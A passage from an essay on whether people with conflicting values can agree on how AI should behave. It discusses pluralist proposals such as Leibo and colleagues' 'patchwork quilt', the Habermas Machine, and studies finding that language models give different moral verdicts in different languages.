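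Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that the result depends on how much power each party has and on what happens if the talks fail. They also suggest that timing matters, because people do not yet know what they would want after long reflection and so might now agree to a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew how it would affect them. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the ignorance is real. But the ignorance would not last, and the villager already has a fairly good idea of what he will want.

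### Planning for permanent disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the hope of agreement on values. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that much thinking about AI depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Similarly, they think people can build an account of AI safety without assuming convergence.

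Their reason for doubting the axiom supports the argument from milieu. Children learn some rules that every society needs and others peculiar to their own, but people punish violations of both in much the same way. A villager who was scolded equally for stealing and for whistling at dusk has no obvious way to tell which rule every society needs. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a person using only her own culture's vocabulary can't tell which of her moral principles other cultures might also accept. They say the same of standards for judging arguments, which may appeal to experiment in one place and to sacred texts or the wisdom of elders in another.

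The words "using only the vocabulary of her own culture" matter because the port resident can ask the sailors whether people whistle at dusk where they come from. Exposure is therefore quite a good way to find out which principles other cultures share, even if it doesn't show which are correct.

Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, Leibo and colleagues ask how people who disagree can live together. Their answer owes a good deal to Rorty, from whom they take the image of society as a patchwork quilt. They think courts, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together, and they want AI systems to behave appropriately in each setting. They recommend four things:

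- AI systems should have detailed information about where they are and whom they are dealing with.
- Communities should be able to adjust the rules for the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share control.

They deny that this is relativism. A quilt can be stitched well or badly whatever its pattern, and researchers can similarly study which institutions keep conflict under control.

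The strongest objection concerns who sets the limits. The headman would adjust his village's AI to answer only the heads of the founding families. The widow, who belongs to the same community, would adjust it differently. If the wider society overrules the headman, it imposes a principle of equality that he rejects. If it lets him decide, the AI helps to keep her quiet, even though the village may be peaceful.

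Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence often depends on procedural rules and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They see these norms as products of history and defend them for practical reasons. This defence will convince many people with very different values, because peace is useful to them. But a ruler strong enough to impose peace on his own terms has little practical reason to share power, and Leibo and colleagues cite research on people who put sacred values above survival. They would have to claim that living together is more than useful in order to say that the ruler or such people are wrong. Their approach may still be the best available for an AI used by both the village and the port, but it still requires a moral judgement about whose silence is acceptable.

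### What language models can show

In 2024, Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to help people find common ground. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by a voting rule. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system was designed to produce statements that the group's members would endorse. They all lived in one country, and nobody outside the group had a say.

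Some people might also hope to learn about moral reasoning from language models, whose training text comes from more cultures than any port resident could meet. If exposure to many doctrines were enough to make reasoning impartial, one might expect a model to give the same moral verdict whatever language the question is in.

Studies published in 2025 found that models often answer differently in different languages. Farid and colleagues translated two sets of moral questions into five languages and found that verdicts changed with the language. Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models dilemmas about whose lives to save, in more than 100 languages, and found that how closely the models' choices matched human preferences varied by language. Jackson Lu and two colleagues found that models gave more group-minded answers to psychological tests in Chinese than in English.

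Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, studied the reasons models rely on. They gave small models a list of 37 grounds for moral decisions, drawn from philosophy and psychology, and had them choose the relevant ones for each situation. In one example, the choice was reasoning from first principles when the prompt was in English, and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, when the same situation was given in Korean. Lee and colleagues take the choice of contractarianism to reflect Confucian values. That seems doubtful, since the best-known contractarians are European and American philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes.

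Their results also suggest that some of the differences between languages arise because models are less capable in some languages than in others. In their main test, a model has to judge a situation from the point of view of a described character, whose priorities determine the correct answer. One model scored about 64 out of 100 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 53 in Korean, Hindi and Malay, for which there is less training text. Since the model was not expressing its own values, the lower score reflects worse performance at the task. When a model's own verdict changes between English and Malay, it may likewise have misread the Malay. Lee and colleagues also found that how much training in one language helped in another depended on the similarity of the languages, not of the cultures, which is a reason for caution about treating language as a stand-in for culture.

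Other researchers have compared models' answers with surveys of people. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues reported that the answers of several OpenAI models were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For most countries, telling the newer models to answer as someone from that country brought their answers closer to the local ones. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that changing how the questions are presented can alter which culture a model appears to resemble. All these studies used models that are older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the particular patterns may have changed.

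Even a stable pattern would be weak evidence of reflection. A model first learns to predict what people write, and it should predict different views on family duty from a Korean speaker than from an American. If the villager changed his mind, it was because the preacher raised an objection he could not answer, and nothing in this training corresponds to that. Companies then train their models further to give answers the companies consider acceptable, so a model that gave the same verdict in every language might only be applying one company's rules consistently.

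An experiment by Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, comes closer to the situation in the port. They had several copies of a model discuss a task, sometimes assigning each copy a different country, and told some of them to ask the others questions. In scenarios that tested for gender stereotypes, groups whose members asked questions gave stereotyped answers about 15 percentage points less often. This mildly supports the idea that questioning helps. But Borah and colleagues warn that the assigned countries are a prompting device and do not faithfully represent real cultures. All the copies in a discussion also share one model and its training. If that training had biased the model towards parents, copies assigned different countries could question each other at length without mentioning the bias.
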